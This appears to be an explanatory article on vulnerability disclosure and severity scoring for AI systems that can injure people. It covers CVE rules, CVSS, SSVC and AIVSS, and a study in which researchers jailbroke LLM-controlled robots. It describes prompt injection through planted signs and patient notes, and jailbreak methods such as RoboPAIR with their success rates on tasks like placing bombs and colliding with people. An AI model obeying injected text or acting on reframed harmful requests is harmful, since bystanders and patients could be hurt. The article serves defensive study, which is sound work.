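# Warnings about AI vulnerabilities that could endanger human life, and how they are assessed

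## What a vulnerability warning is and how it travels from finder to fix

A vulnerability warning is a notice that someone could exploit a weakness in a product to make it do something its owner or maker did not intend. Researchers, companies and public agencies routinely issue such warnings about ordinary software. Now that makers put AI models in charge of robots, cars, medical tools and household devices, some warnings concern machines that could injure a person. These warnings usually rest on a demonstration in which researchers deliberately made a product, or a simulation of one, misbehave and described what happened. A sound demonstration shows that the harm is possible, but not how likely it is or whether the machine on sale today still has the weakness.

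### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident

Warnings use four easily confused terms, including "flaw" and "incident". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines them for a shared form on which anyone could report a problem with an AI system. A flaw, the broadest term, is any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a breach of a policy, written or merely understood, about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of the system. It need not involve an attacker or have hurt anyone yet. An incident is an event that has led to harm, loss or a breach of policy.

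The paper defines both "hazard" and "vulnerability" as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers use the first term and security professionals use the second. A more useful distinction is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and the form includes a question about this. A robot whose brakes fail in the rain has a hazard. If a stranger can switch the brakes off by radio, the robot has a vulnerability. An incident occurs if the stranger does so and the robot hits a pedestrian.

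The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), uses a more technical test. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that an attacker can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means that secrets leak, someone alters data or commands, or the product stops working. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a security policy, but it does not mention bodily injury. A robot arm that an attacker can swing at a person qualifies because the attacker has gained control of its commands, and it would qualify even if nobody were nearby.

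### Software faults and model weaknesses

In a hypothetical example, a delivery robot carries parcels along pavements, and its maker runs a remote-support service so that staff can steer it when it gets stuck. The service carries out every command without checking who sent it, so a stranger could drive the robot into traffic. This is a software fault. A programmer can add the missing check, and the maker can send out an update that removes the flaw from every robot that installs it.

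The same robot chooses its path with a trained model that interprets camera images, including written signs. Someone puts up a notice telling delivery robots to cross the road, and the model treats it as an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, in which an AI system follows text that someone has placed in material it reads. The model learned from its training data to act on text, so there is no faulty line of code that a programmer could correct to make it distinguish a city's sign from a prankster's.

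That makes it a model weakness, which the maker can reduce by retraining the model on examples of false notices, filtering out suspicious text before the model receives it, or limiting what the robot may do. Retraining and filtering lower the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve their aim, but usually not to zero. But if a separate controller keeps the wheels on the pavement except at mapped crossings, the robot stays out of traffic elsewhere even when the notice fools the model.

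Security people disagree about whether a model weakness counts as a vulnerability. NVIDIA, which sells chips and software for AI and so has a stake in the answer, argues that a model's statistical behaviours, including its susceptibility to hostile inputs, fall outside CVE's definition. The company compares the model to a database that works as designed but receives queries that an application should have screened, so the fault lies in the application. By this reasoning, the maker of the delivery robot, not the supplier of the model, must deal with the false notice.

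The catalogue's rules do not plainly support the exclusion, though the argument for it has some merit because the most dependable remedy in the example is outside the model. Under the CVE Program's current text, in force since 25 August 2026, nobody may grant or refuse a number solely because the technology is AI, and anyone who cannot reach a clear decision should lean towards granting one. But under another rule, a way around an inherently imperfect protection should not ordinarily count as a vulnerability, which on a plain reading could exclude many tricks for getting past a filter. Two makers can therefore treat similar weaknesses differently, and a missing CVE number is poor evidence that a weakness is harmless.

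### From private report to publication

Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker about a flaw privately, then publishing it after a fix or an agreed period. The delivery robot's missing check can illustrate these steps.

The finder first writes to the maker, through a security address or a reporting form, and explains the fault in enough detail for an engineer to repeat the attack. The maker acknowledges the report, and its engineers try to reproduce the result on their own robot. A missing check is quick to confirm, because the robot either obeys the stranger's command or it doesn't. A model weakness is harder to reproduce, because the same notice may fool the robot on one approach and not on the next. A good report therefore gives the number of attempts, the number of successes and the exact version of the model.

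Next the maker rates the severity, commonly with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), though some organisations use a method called SSVC to decide how urgently to act. The maker then writes the fix, often with the finder's help. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, suggests patches itself. Project Zero (2019) describes several first attempts by makers that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

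A patch protects users only once it reaches their devices. Willis (2025), writing for the same team, describes a delay that outsiders rarely notice, between a supplier having a fix ready for a component and other companies adopting that fix in the products they build with it. Robots that contain other firms' chips or software face the same delay. Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried to shorten this delay by announcing the maker and product concerned within about a week of each vulnerability report, without giving technical details.

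The fault also needs a CVE number, so that everyone discussing it knows they mean the same one. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign it. Many are makers that number the faults in their own products. Others are research groups, national response teams and operators of bug bounties, which pay finders for reports. The authority whose remit fits best, often the maker, gets the first chance to assign the number.

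If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses to assign a number, or stays silent for 72 hours, a supervising body within the CVE Program must judge the case itself. If it finds a vulnerability, it must direct another authority to assign the number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. If the flaw is still private and the request fails because the maker denies that a vulnerability exists, the finder must go through a dispute procedure.

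A number means that an authority found reasonable evidence of a vulnerability and that the flaw is public or soon will be. It does not include a rating, and it does not mean the flaw has been fixed, because authorities should assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. They should not assign them for products that were never publicly available, so an attack on a laboratory prototype would normally not receive one.

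In the last step, publication, the maker issues an advisory, the finder usually publishes an account of the work, and the authority adds a record to the catalogue within 72 hours of making the number public. The record then passes to the United States' National Vulnerability Database, according to a diagram of the process by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC is part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and mediates between finders and makers.

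### How long the finder waits

The waiting period before a vulnerability is published varies. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system.

For years the best-known disclosure deadline was that of Google's Project Zero, which gave the maker 90 days to produce a fix and users 30 more to install it. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced a new policy on 13 November 2026. The team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw to the maker, whether or not a fix exists, with no extra month. The deadline will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs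 after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). The AI company Anthropic is also shortening its deadline for flaws that its models find in other people's software. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. It will negotiate over software that is hard to update, such as that of critical infrastructure.

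These periods bind only the organisations that adopt them. A university group that hacks a robot may agree with the maker on any date, or may not agree on one at all.

Deadlines exist because letting makers choose the date worked badly. Project Zero's researchers had done that for more than a decade before the team was formed, and many fixes took over six months while some never came. Under deadlines, makers had failed to deliver a patch in time for 95 of 2,131 reports (4.5%) by July 2025. This is Project Zero's own count, and its reports went to makers of products such as operating systems, phones and chipsets, so it is weak evidence of how a small robotics company would behave.

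The obvious objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it helps attackers. Project Zero's older answer was that its reports typically describe only one of several faults an attack needs, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found another way in. That reasoning applies poorly to model weaknesses, because when the whole attack is a sentence on a sign, printing the sentence publishes a finished attack. The answer is also less convincing for software now, since Silvanovich reports that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, help attackers turn a patch into a working attack almost at once. The newer argument for short deadlines is that, with many people using such tools, an attacker may well find the same flaw while the maker is still keeping it quiet.

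Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws, draw their engineers away from worse ones, and lead some companies to give up trying. This is partly why the team is shortening the period in stages. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins warns that software maintainers will eventually burn out. Short deadlines are a further concern for robots that move among people, because a hurried change to their controls can itself be dangerous, and testing it takes time.

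### When the maker does not answer

CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that a finder who hears nothing back from the maker can give it notice and then publish, or ask CERT/CC for help reaching it. CERT/CC usually responds within a day or two. If it accepts the case, it contacts the maker, withholds the finder's name on request, and can assign a CVE number if the maker isn't authorized to assign one or declines to. The notes CERT/CC publishes include the maker's statement even if the maker disputes the finding.

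CERT/CC gives priority to flaws with high severity scores, adjusted for how widely people use the product, and often declines reports about software with few users. It could therefore decline a report about a robot that has sold a few hundred units, however hard the robot can hit someone. The finder may then try the maker again and, if that fails, publish alone. CERT/CC advises finders in that position to release enough for users to understand the problem and protect themselves, but not a complete working attack. The finder owns the information and may publish it at any time, unless a confidentiality agreement forbids it.

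Some makers respond to a warning but decline to fix anything. Under its earlier policy, Project Zero answered a refusal by making the report public, along with its own assessment of the maker's reasons.

### Five questions to put to a warning

1. What did the researchers test: a simulation, a laboratory set-up or a product on sale? A simulation can show that a model issues a dangerous command, but the real machine may have an emergency stop or a speed limit that the simulation lacks. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, complain that most adversarial testing of AI examines the model alone and neglects the system around it. The neglect can mislead in both directions, since the surrounding system may block an attack or open a new way in.

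2. What access did the attacker need? Sending a message from another country is a different matter from standing within radio range, holding the owner's password or opening the casing with a screwdriver. It also matters whether the owner has to do something first, such as ask an assistant to read out a message.

3. What injury could follow? The answer depends on the machine's weight, speed and surroundings, or on what a patient or doctor would do with false advice. Researchers sometimes demonstrate the dangerous act itself, and sometimes demonstrate control of the device and infer the rest. The inference may be sound, but it is weaker evidence.

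4. Whom did the finders tell, and when? With the date of the first report, a reader can check whether the maker had 45 days, 90 days or none before publication. The maker's reply belongs here too, including a reply that the behaviour is intended.

5. What did the maker repair? For a software fault, a good answer names the corrected version and says whether devices update themselves or wait for their owners to act. For a model weakness it gives the attack success rate before and after the change, preferably measured by someone who altered the attack to get around the new defence. If the maker reports only that the original demonstration no longer works, it may have blocked one wording and left the weakness in place.

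## How severity is scored when people could be hurt

Most published vulnerabilities carry a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which rates technical severity, meaning how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much information or control the attacker gains. A flaw scored 9 may therefore be less dangerous to life than one scored 6. The formula in version 3.1, which many published scores still use, does not include injury. Version 4.0 can account for injury, but not in the part of the score that makers publish. Other methods start from the injury a flaw could cause, and one of them produces no score.

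A hypothetical hospital pump makes the methods easier to compare. It feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein, and an AI model adjusts the dose according to the patient's breathing and pulse. The pump's maintenance service accepts new settings from any computer on the ward's network without a password. An attacker on that network can read the patient's name, stop the pump or change the dose, and too high a dose could kill the patient.

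### The CVSS 3.1 formula

FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer security response teams, owns CVSS and released version 3.1 in 2019. An assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics. Seven of them have the numerical weights below, which come from *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022).

| Metric | Values and weights |
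|---|---|
| Attack vector (where the attacker must be) | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical contact 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Loss of integrity | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |
| Loss of availability | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

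The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, gives the arithmetic in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. In the ordinary case it has four steps:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Combined loss = 1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined loss
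- Base score = exploitability + impact, with a ceiling of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the score is also zero. The eighth metric, scope, records whether the attack reaches beyond the security authority of the flawed component. If it does, the impact becomes 7.52 × (combined loss − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined loss − 0.02)¹⁵, and the sum of impact and exploitability is multiplied by 1.08. The weights for low and high privileges also rise, to 0.68 and 0.50.

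The attacker must be on a network adjacent to the pump but needs no password, special preparation or help from a nurse. Exploitability is therefore 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 2.84. The attacker can change any setting (high integrity loss), stop the pump (high availability loss) and learn only a name (low confidentiality loss), so the combined loss is 1 − 0.78 × 0.44 × 0.44, or 0.849. That makes the impact 5.45 and the base score 8.3. CVSS labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 High and scores of 9.0 or more Critical.

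The same vulnerability in the ward's label printer would also score 8.3. A stranger on the network could alter every label, stop the machine and read a name or two, so the values are identical, although the printer attack would ruin some labels and the pump attack may kill somebody. Two vulnerabilities that allow the same fatal dose can also score differently. If the pump accepted new settings only through a socket on its casing, the attack vector value would fall to 0.20 and the score to 6.4, which is Medium. The score would fall because far fewer people can reach the socket than the network. A Medium score therefore doesn't mean that the danger to the patient is medium.

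The constants in the equation reflect what a group of computer security specialists thought serious, and have no deeper theory behind them. As Mell and colleagues recount, members of the FIRST group that maintains CVSS took a set of real vulnerabilities, described each in terms of the metrics, and labelled it with one of five levels of severity. Hired mathematicians then looked for an equation that would place each vulnerability within the range of scores for its level. They did not fully succeed, so the specification allows a deviation of up to half a point. Nobody has published a reason for the equation's use of the fifteenth power.

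Specialists in healthcare and industrial systems had long complained that CVSS could give misleading scores in their fields, according to SecurityWeek. To address this, version 3.1 introduced a framework for extensions, which let the safety, automotive or healthcare sectors add their own metrics alongside the official ones without changing the official score.

### What CVSS 4.0 added

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) drops scope and has the assessor rate losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability twice, first in the flawed product itself (the "vulnerable system") and then in anything affected downstream (the "subsequent systems"). FIRST expressly includes human safety among the things that can suffer a downstream impact. Version 4.0 also has two features named Safety, which do very different things.

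One is a supplemental metric called Safety, a label of Present or Negligible that the maker may attach to its score. CERT/CC's *Safety* bases the boundary between the two values on IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems on which people's safety depends. Negligible means minor injuries at worst, and Present covers everything from one major injury to many deaths. Supplemental metrics never change the score. docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation of a scoring program, quotes the specification's rule that suppliers may provide a value for Safety or not "as they see fit". Readers therefore cannot tell from a missing label whether the product can hurt anyone.

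The other feature, also named Safety, does affect the score. It is a value above High that assessors can choose when rating the loss of integrity or availability in a subsequent system. According to CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ4*, it applies when exploitation could predictably injure a person. But the value is available only in the "modified" versions of those two metrics, which belong to the environmental group. FIRST assigns that group to the organisation that uses the product, reasoning that only the user knows where the product is deployed and what depends on it. Makers and public databases typically publish only the base score. A published base score therefore cannot include the Safety value for any product, including hospital pumps and the Unitree robots affected by CVE-2025-35027.

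How much the Safety value changes the score depends on the rest of the assessment. Version 4.0 replaces the old single equation with a table. It sorts the chosen values into six groups of related metrics and gives each group a level, and the table lists a score for each combination of levels. That score is for the worst case with that combination, and milder cases score a fraction of a point lower. The Safety value raises the group for subsequent systems to its highest level. The pump's scores are shown below, and every row uses the same values for access and for losses inside the pump.

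| What the assessor records about the patient | Who can record it | Score | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The maker | 7.2 | High |
| Supplemental label "Safety: Present" | The maker | 7.2 | High |
| High loss of integrity in a subsequent system | The maker | 8.4 | High |
| Safety value for integrity in a subsequent system | The hospital | 9.3 | Critical |

The table entry for the last row is 9.4, and the calculation subtracts 0.13 because the attack causes no other downstream loss. The third row depends on judgement, and two makers acting in good faith could score it differently. Since FIRST counts human safety as a possible downstream impact, one could argue that a corrupted dose is a high loss of integrity beyond the pump, while the other may see no second system there. Their published scores for the same pump would differ by 1.2 points.

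The score also depends on the version of CVSS. The pump that scores 7.2 under version 4.0 scored 8.3 under version 3.1. FIRST asks publishers to label each score by the metrics used: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BE if environmental metrics were added, CVSS-BT if the score accounts for whether attackers have working methods, and CVSS-BTE if it includes both. It also requires them to print the vector, an abbreviated list of every value chosen. In a vector, MSI:S or MSA:S means that an assessor raised the score because people could be injured, while S:P is only the supplemental label.

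A hospital with a security department can make the adjustment in a few minutes. (The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such pumps, has its own test, which directly assesses harm to the patient.) A family with a robot in the kitchen is also the "consumer" to whom FIRST leaves the environmental metrics, but it will almost certainly never fill them in. The people with the least technical help therefore get a score without the Safety value.

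### SSVC: a decision in place of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which CERT/CC's parent institute developed with the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses a decision tree instead of a numerical score. The person responsible for a product answers a short series of questions, and the answers lead to an instruction. An organisation that uses the product is told to defer the repair, make it in the next scheduled round, make it before then, or make it immediately. CISA runs its own version for US government bodies and critical infrastructure.

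One of the questions concerns injury. CERT/CC's *Safety Impact* offers four answers, named after the consequence categories in IEC 61508.

| Level | Physical harm | Another condition that is enough by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at worst | Operators must step in, but can easily keep the system safe |
| Marginal | Major injuries to one or more people | The safety margin has gone, though nobody has come to harm |
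| Critical | Loss of life | Keeping the system safe is beyond the operators' abilities |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths | The operator is dead or incapacitated |

The definitions also cover damage to the environment, financial ruin and psychological harm. A flaw qualifies for a severity level if any one kind of harm reaches that level. Oddly, a patient's death counts as critical, while the death of the technician who runs the equipment counts as catastrophic, presumably because nobody is then left in control.

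The four levels separate cases that share one CVSS label. A flaw in a warehouse robot that can break an arm and a flaw in a chemical plant that can poison a suburb are both "Safety: Present", but the first is marginal and the second is catastrophic. The pump flaw's level depends on how many pumps an attacker can reach. An attacker who can reach one pump can kill one patient, which makes the flaw critical. If the hospital has forty pumps on the same network, all with the open maintenance service, the flaw is catastrophic.

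An organisation that uses the product then combines the safety impact with the mission impact, which is the effect on its own essential work. The result, called human impact, ranges from low to very high. It is low if the safety impact is negligible and there is little disruption. It is high if one person could die, even if the wards carry on almost as normal. It is very high if several people could die, whatever happens to the hospital's work, or if the hospital's mission fails completely, even if nobody is hurt. The tree then combines human impact with three other factors: whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, how exposed the product is to attackers, and whether an attacker could automate the attack.

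SSVC suits a dangerous product better than a published base score does, because assessors consider the possible injury before reaching a decision. But it demands more of them. CERT/CC says that an assessor should know what backup measures exist and what operators could do to compensate, but gives no general method for finding out. Two hospitals with the same pump may reach different decisions if a nurse checks every dose at one and the pump runs unattended at night at the other. The method is meant to allow this, but it means that SSVC cannot supply the single figure that reporters and purchasing departments want.

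### Methods for robots, vehicles and AI agents

Researchers at Alias Robotics, a Spanish company that sells security for robots, made the most direct attempt to include injury in a CVSS-style score. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* that CVSS could not capture the severity of a flaw in a machine whose safety depends on its security. Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) keeps the CVSS metrics and adds one for safety, which distinguishes danger to people from danger to the surroundings. It also includes how long the flaw has been known and makes finer distinctions about where the attacker must be, since a port on the outside of a robot is easier to reach than one behind a panel. Because safety is part of the score, whoever finds the flaw can rate the danger without waiting for the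 customer. Alias Robotics used RVSS alongside CVSS in its public database of robot vulnerabilities. The CVE catalogue and the National Vulnerability Database still use CVSS, so readers will seldom see RVSS in a warning.

Carmakers and their suppliers use the threat analysis and risk assessment described in ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for the cybersecurity of road vehicles. United Nations rules that many countries apply give them a strong reason to do so, because they make managing cyber risk a condition for approving new vehicle types. The assessor imagines an attack on some part of the vehicle and rates the damage to road users separately from the attack's feasibility. The damage gets one of four ratings, from negligible to severe, for each of safety, money, the operation of the vehicle and privacy, and fatal injury counts as severe. Feasibility ranges from very low to high, and assessors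 often rate it by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment the attack would take. A table then converts each pair of ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to remove the risk, reduce it, share it (with an insurer, say) or accept it.

Suppose a flaw lets a stranger disable a car's brakes, but specialists need several months and a dismantled car to exploit it. The impact is severe and the feasibility very low, so the risk value may be modest. If someone then publishes a tool that disables the brakes in a minute, the feasibility rating and the risk value both rise, while the impact rating stays the same. A CVSS score combines the ease of an attack and its consequences into one number, but this method also shows them separately, so a safety engineer can refuse to accept any severe outcome, however hard the attack looks. The method's weakness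 for outsiders is that manufacturers assess their own products and rarely publish the results.

The nearest thing to a standard for AI agents, systems in which a model plans and acts through other software, is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It comes from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, and is intended for organisations that build or run such agents. Version 0.8 dates from 19 March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). AIVSS is based on the idea that a flaw matters more when the software around it can act without supervision.

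The method starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift. OWASP lists ten features of the agent: autonomy, access to tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and the ability to modify itself. The assessor gives each one 0, 0.5 or 1 and adds them up. Then:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of features ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
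- AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated the attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 if protections are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

One of OWASP's examples is an agent that runs a city's water treatment. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds it false data, and the agent shuts off the supply. The CVSS score is 6.9, a Medium. The ten features add up to 7.5, so the uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 2.26, and the final score is 9.2, a Critical. The increase doesn't reflect the danger to the public, because none of the features concerns injury. OWASP's CVSS assessment also records no loss in any subsequent system, although the city has lost its water. An agent that ran a golf course's sprinklers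 with the same access and freedom to act would also score 9.2.

The mitigation factor can also push a score below its CVSS starting point, which OWASP describes as the floor on which the uplift rests. With strong protections, the water agent's score falls from 9.2 to 6.1, below its initial 6.9. OWASP calls the factor's value of 0.67 provisional and says it will adjust it as organisations report results. The scheme's advice on large uplifts is sound. When the agent's freedom accounts for most of the score, OWASP tells the organisation to restrict what the agent may do, because patching the flaw alone will leave much of the risk in place.

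### How far raters agree

All of these methods depend on people choosing the right values. Two kinds of study bear on CVSS, and they measure different things.

Mell and colleagues tested whether the version 3.1 equation reflects the opinion of the experts who maintain it. They took 66 combinations of metric values that together account for 90% of the entries in the National Vulnerability Database. Twelve members of the maintaining group compared the combinations in pairs and judged whether one was worse, much worse, or equal to the other. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one. The researchers calculated that the official scores would have to move by 0.13 points on average, and 0.40 at most, to agree completely with the merged ranking. This is less than the half point that the specification allows.

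That is good evidence that the equation works once the values are in place. However, the experts saw only the values, and nobody asked them to read a description of a flaw and decide whether its complexity was low or high. The comparison also included nothing about patients or pedestrians, so a close match to the experts' opinion doesn't show how well the equation accounts for injury.

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested the earlier step by asking 196 CVSS users to assess descriptions of common kinds of vulnerability. Participants disagreed on the values of particular metrics, even for some of the most widespread kinds of flaw. When 59 of them assessed the same vulnerabilities again in a follow-up survey, 68% gave a different severity rating from their earlier one. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from individuals judging inconsistently,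 and not only from rival schools of thought. Most participants knew about the problems and still considered CVSS useful. These were ordinary software flaws, which CVSS is meant to score, and it would be surprising if people agreed better about robots or language models.

In an OWASP example, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant off its purpose through conversation. OWASP records that the attack needs active user interaction because the attacker must engage in a dialogue, but FIRST defines user interaction as participation by a human other than the attacker. OWASP's choice gives a CVSS score of 2.1 (Low). Changing that one value to "None" raises the score to 6.3 (Medium). OWASP writes a scoring standard and still misapplied this definition, so an overworked engineer at a robot company could too.

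### Why a fixed score suits a model weakness badly

The pump's open maintenance service is a software fault, and CVSS handles its technical side well enough. The attack works every time, on every pump with that version of the software, until the maker fixes the fault. If the weakness were instead in the AI model, which also reads the notes in the patient's electronic file, a sentence planted in those notes could make it raise the dose in one attempt out of twenty.

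CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. FIRST says that attack complexity does not relate to the number of attempts an attacker needs. A newer metric, attack requirements, covers attacks that succeed only under conditions outside the attacker's control and may need repeating. But it has only two values, None and Present, so an attack that works half the time and one that works once in a thousand attempts can receive the same assessment.

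Multiplying the score by the success rate would not help either, because the risk depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt is independent and nobody notices the failures, an attack with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of working at least once in fifty attempts. An attacker who can add a note every few minutes will probably succeed within a day, while one who can try only once has a 5% chance. The same weakness in the same model is therefore almost certain to cause harm in one hospital and unlikely to in another, depending on who can write in the file and whether anyone reads the pump's log.

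The harm varies even more. If a separate controller caps the dose at a safe level, the planted sentence can do no worse than make the patient uncomfortable. If the model is in a chatbot that answers questions about visiting hours, the sentence can't hurt anyone. A company that supplies one model for both purposes cannot give the weakness a single severity rating that is accurate for both. For software with many uses, SSVC requires the combined rating to be no lower than the most severe credible impact. This rule would rate nearly every weakness in a general-purpose language model as critical or worse, because someone will have connected the model to a machine that can injure people. CERT/CC softens the rule by expecting suppliers to know how their immediate customers commonly use the software, and not to trace its use much further down the supply chain unless they have a legal duty to.

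FIRST defines base metrics as qualities that stay constant over time and from one user to the next. The success rate of an attack on a model is not constant in either respect. It can change when the supplier retrains the model, the hospital rewrites the model's standing instructions, or an attacker finds more effective wording. A score from March may therefore describe a model that is no longer in use by June.

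OWASP acknowledges the difficulty and says that assessment of AI agents must shift from whether someone can exploit a flaw to how likely that is. Its formula barely makes this shift, because unpredictability is only one of the ten features and can change the water agent's score by at most 0.3 points. Unpredictability also always raises the score, although an unpredictable model may be harder to attack reliably. OWASP is now working on a companion method based on SSVC, which seems more promising because a decision tree can take into account what the agent controls.

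Defenders of CVSS reply that its critics expect more of it than FIRST promised. FIRST says that threats to life or property are outside the scope of CVSS, and tells users to weigh them separately when deciding what to repair first. A base score describes the reasonable worst case across all the places where a product might run. It gives makers, customers and researchers a common starting point, and because the vector is public, anyone who disagrees with a value can change it and recalculate. Ignoring the number of attempts is also defensible in ordinary computer security, where a program can easily repeat a failed attack thousands of times. A rough score that everyone understands may also get a model weakness repaired sooner than a careful score that takes longer to produce.

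Much of this defence is fair. A measure of technical severity shouldn't be blamed for failing to predict deaths, and the environmental metrics let a hospital raise its own score. But somebody has to carry out that second step, and for consumer robots and home assistants usually nobody does. The argument that an attacker can freely repeat an attempt also fails for many physical attacks, where the attacker gets only one chance, such as when a car passes or the owner speaks to the device. For a warning about a model weakness, the base score is therefore less useful than the attack success rate and an account of what the model could move, dispense or switch on when the attack worked.

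## Robots controlled by language models: the University of Pennsylvania warning and later tests

In October 2024, engineers at the University of Pennsylvania announced that they had made three robotic systems accept dangerous instructions, with a 100% success rate. The news reached the public through articles such as The Independent's *Huge AI vulnerability could put human life at risk, researchers warn*. The study gives good evidence that a language model's refusals are weak protection in a robot. The danger to life is more of an inference, because one of the three systems only wrote driving plans for video clips, with no car attached, and an attacker needed physical access to the other two.

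### How a spoken request becomes a movement

A language model produces text, so a robot needs other software to turn the text into motion. In *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*, Robey, the study's first author, describes how the Unitree Go2 robot dog does this. He writes that the Go2 then cost as little as $3,500. The owner speaks into a phone app, which converts the speech to text. The app sends the text to a model from OpenAI, together with standing instructions from Unitree that list the robot's functions, such as walking a given distance, sitting down or taking a picture. The model replies with a cheerful sentence and a few lines of code that call those functions. The robot's software then picks out the code and runs it.

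Developers train chat models to refuse requests for text that is harmful wherever it appears, such as instructions for making a bomb. But whether a robot's movement is harmful depends on its surroundings. The same command to walk forward one metre is harmless in an empty room and dangerous if somebody is standing at the top of a staircase. Unitree's standing instructions didn't help the model tell these situations apart. In the translation that Robey published, they give the correct execution of commands absolute priority and contain no rule about keeping clear of people.

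The model may also refuse in words and still issue the command. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) lists this mismatch among the weaknesses exploited by BadRobot, a collection of attacks from 2024. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that BadRobot's 230 malicious requests exposed weaknesses in three well-known research systems for controlling robots.

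Robots are in some ways harder to jailbreak than chatbots. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), another survey, explains that jailbreaks written for chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting code contains logical errors or calls functions that don't exist. A model's record in chat is therefore a poor guide to its safety in a robot, which may be better or worse.

### What the Pennsylvania team tested

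Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, chose three systems that gave the attacker different amounts of access.

- Dolphins is a driving model from NVIDIA that takes a short video and a written question and answers in text. It is open-source, so an attacker can examine all of it.
- The Jackal is a wheeled research robot made by Clearpath Robotics. The team used one with a planner built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attacker knew the planner's design and standing instructions, but the planner could not bypass the robot's lower-level controls.
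- The Go2 was the only one of the three with a commercial voice assistant, and the attacker could only talk to it. The team concluded that it ran on GPT-3.5, partly because the robot said so when asked.

The team set seven tasks for Dolphins, including hitting pedestrians on a crossing, driving off a bridge and ignoring a red light. The Jackal and the Go2 shared another seven: finding the most harmful place for a bomb, blocking a fire exit, looking for weapons, knocking shelves onto a person, entering a forbidden area, spying on people and colliding with someone.

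The researchers compared five ways of asking the robots to do harmful tasks. The first was a plain request. The second followed a refusal with a request for the same movements that left out most of the harmful context. The third put the request into a fixed template, and the fourth used PAIR, an existing program for jailbreaking chatbots. The fifth was their own program, RoboPAIR, in which one language model writes a request and others score the robot's reply for harm and for whether the code would run on that robot. RoboPAIR revises the request for up to ten rounds. With each method, the team made five attempts at each task, or 35 per system, and two human experts checked the outcomes.

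| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Harmful context left out | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed template | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

(PAIR's figure for the Go2 falls to 13 if the program prepares its requests on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5.)

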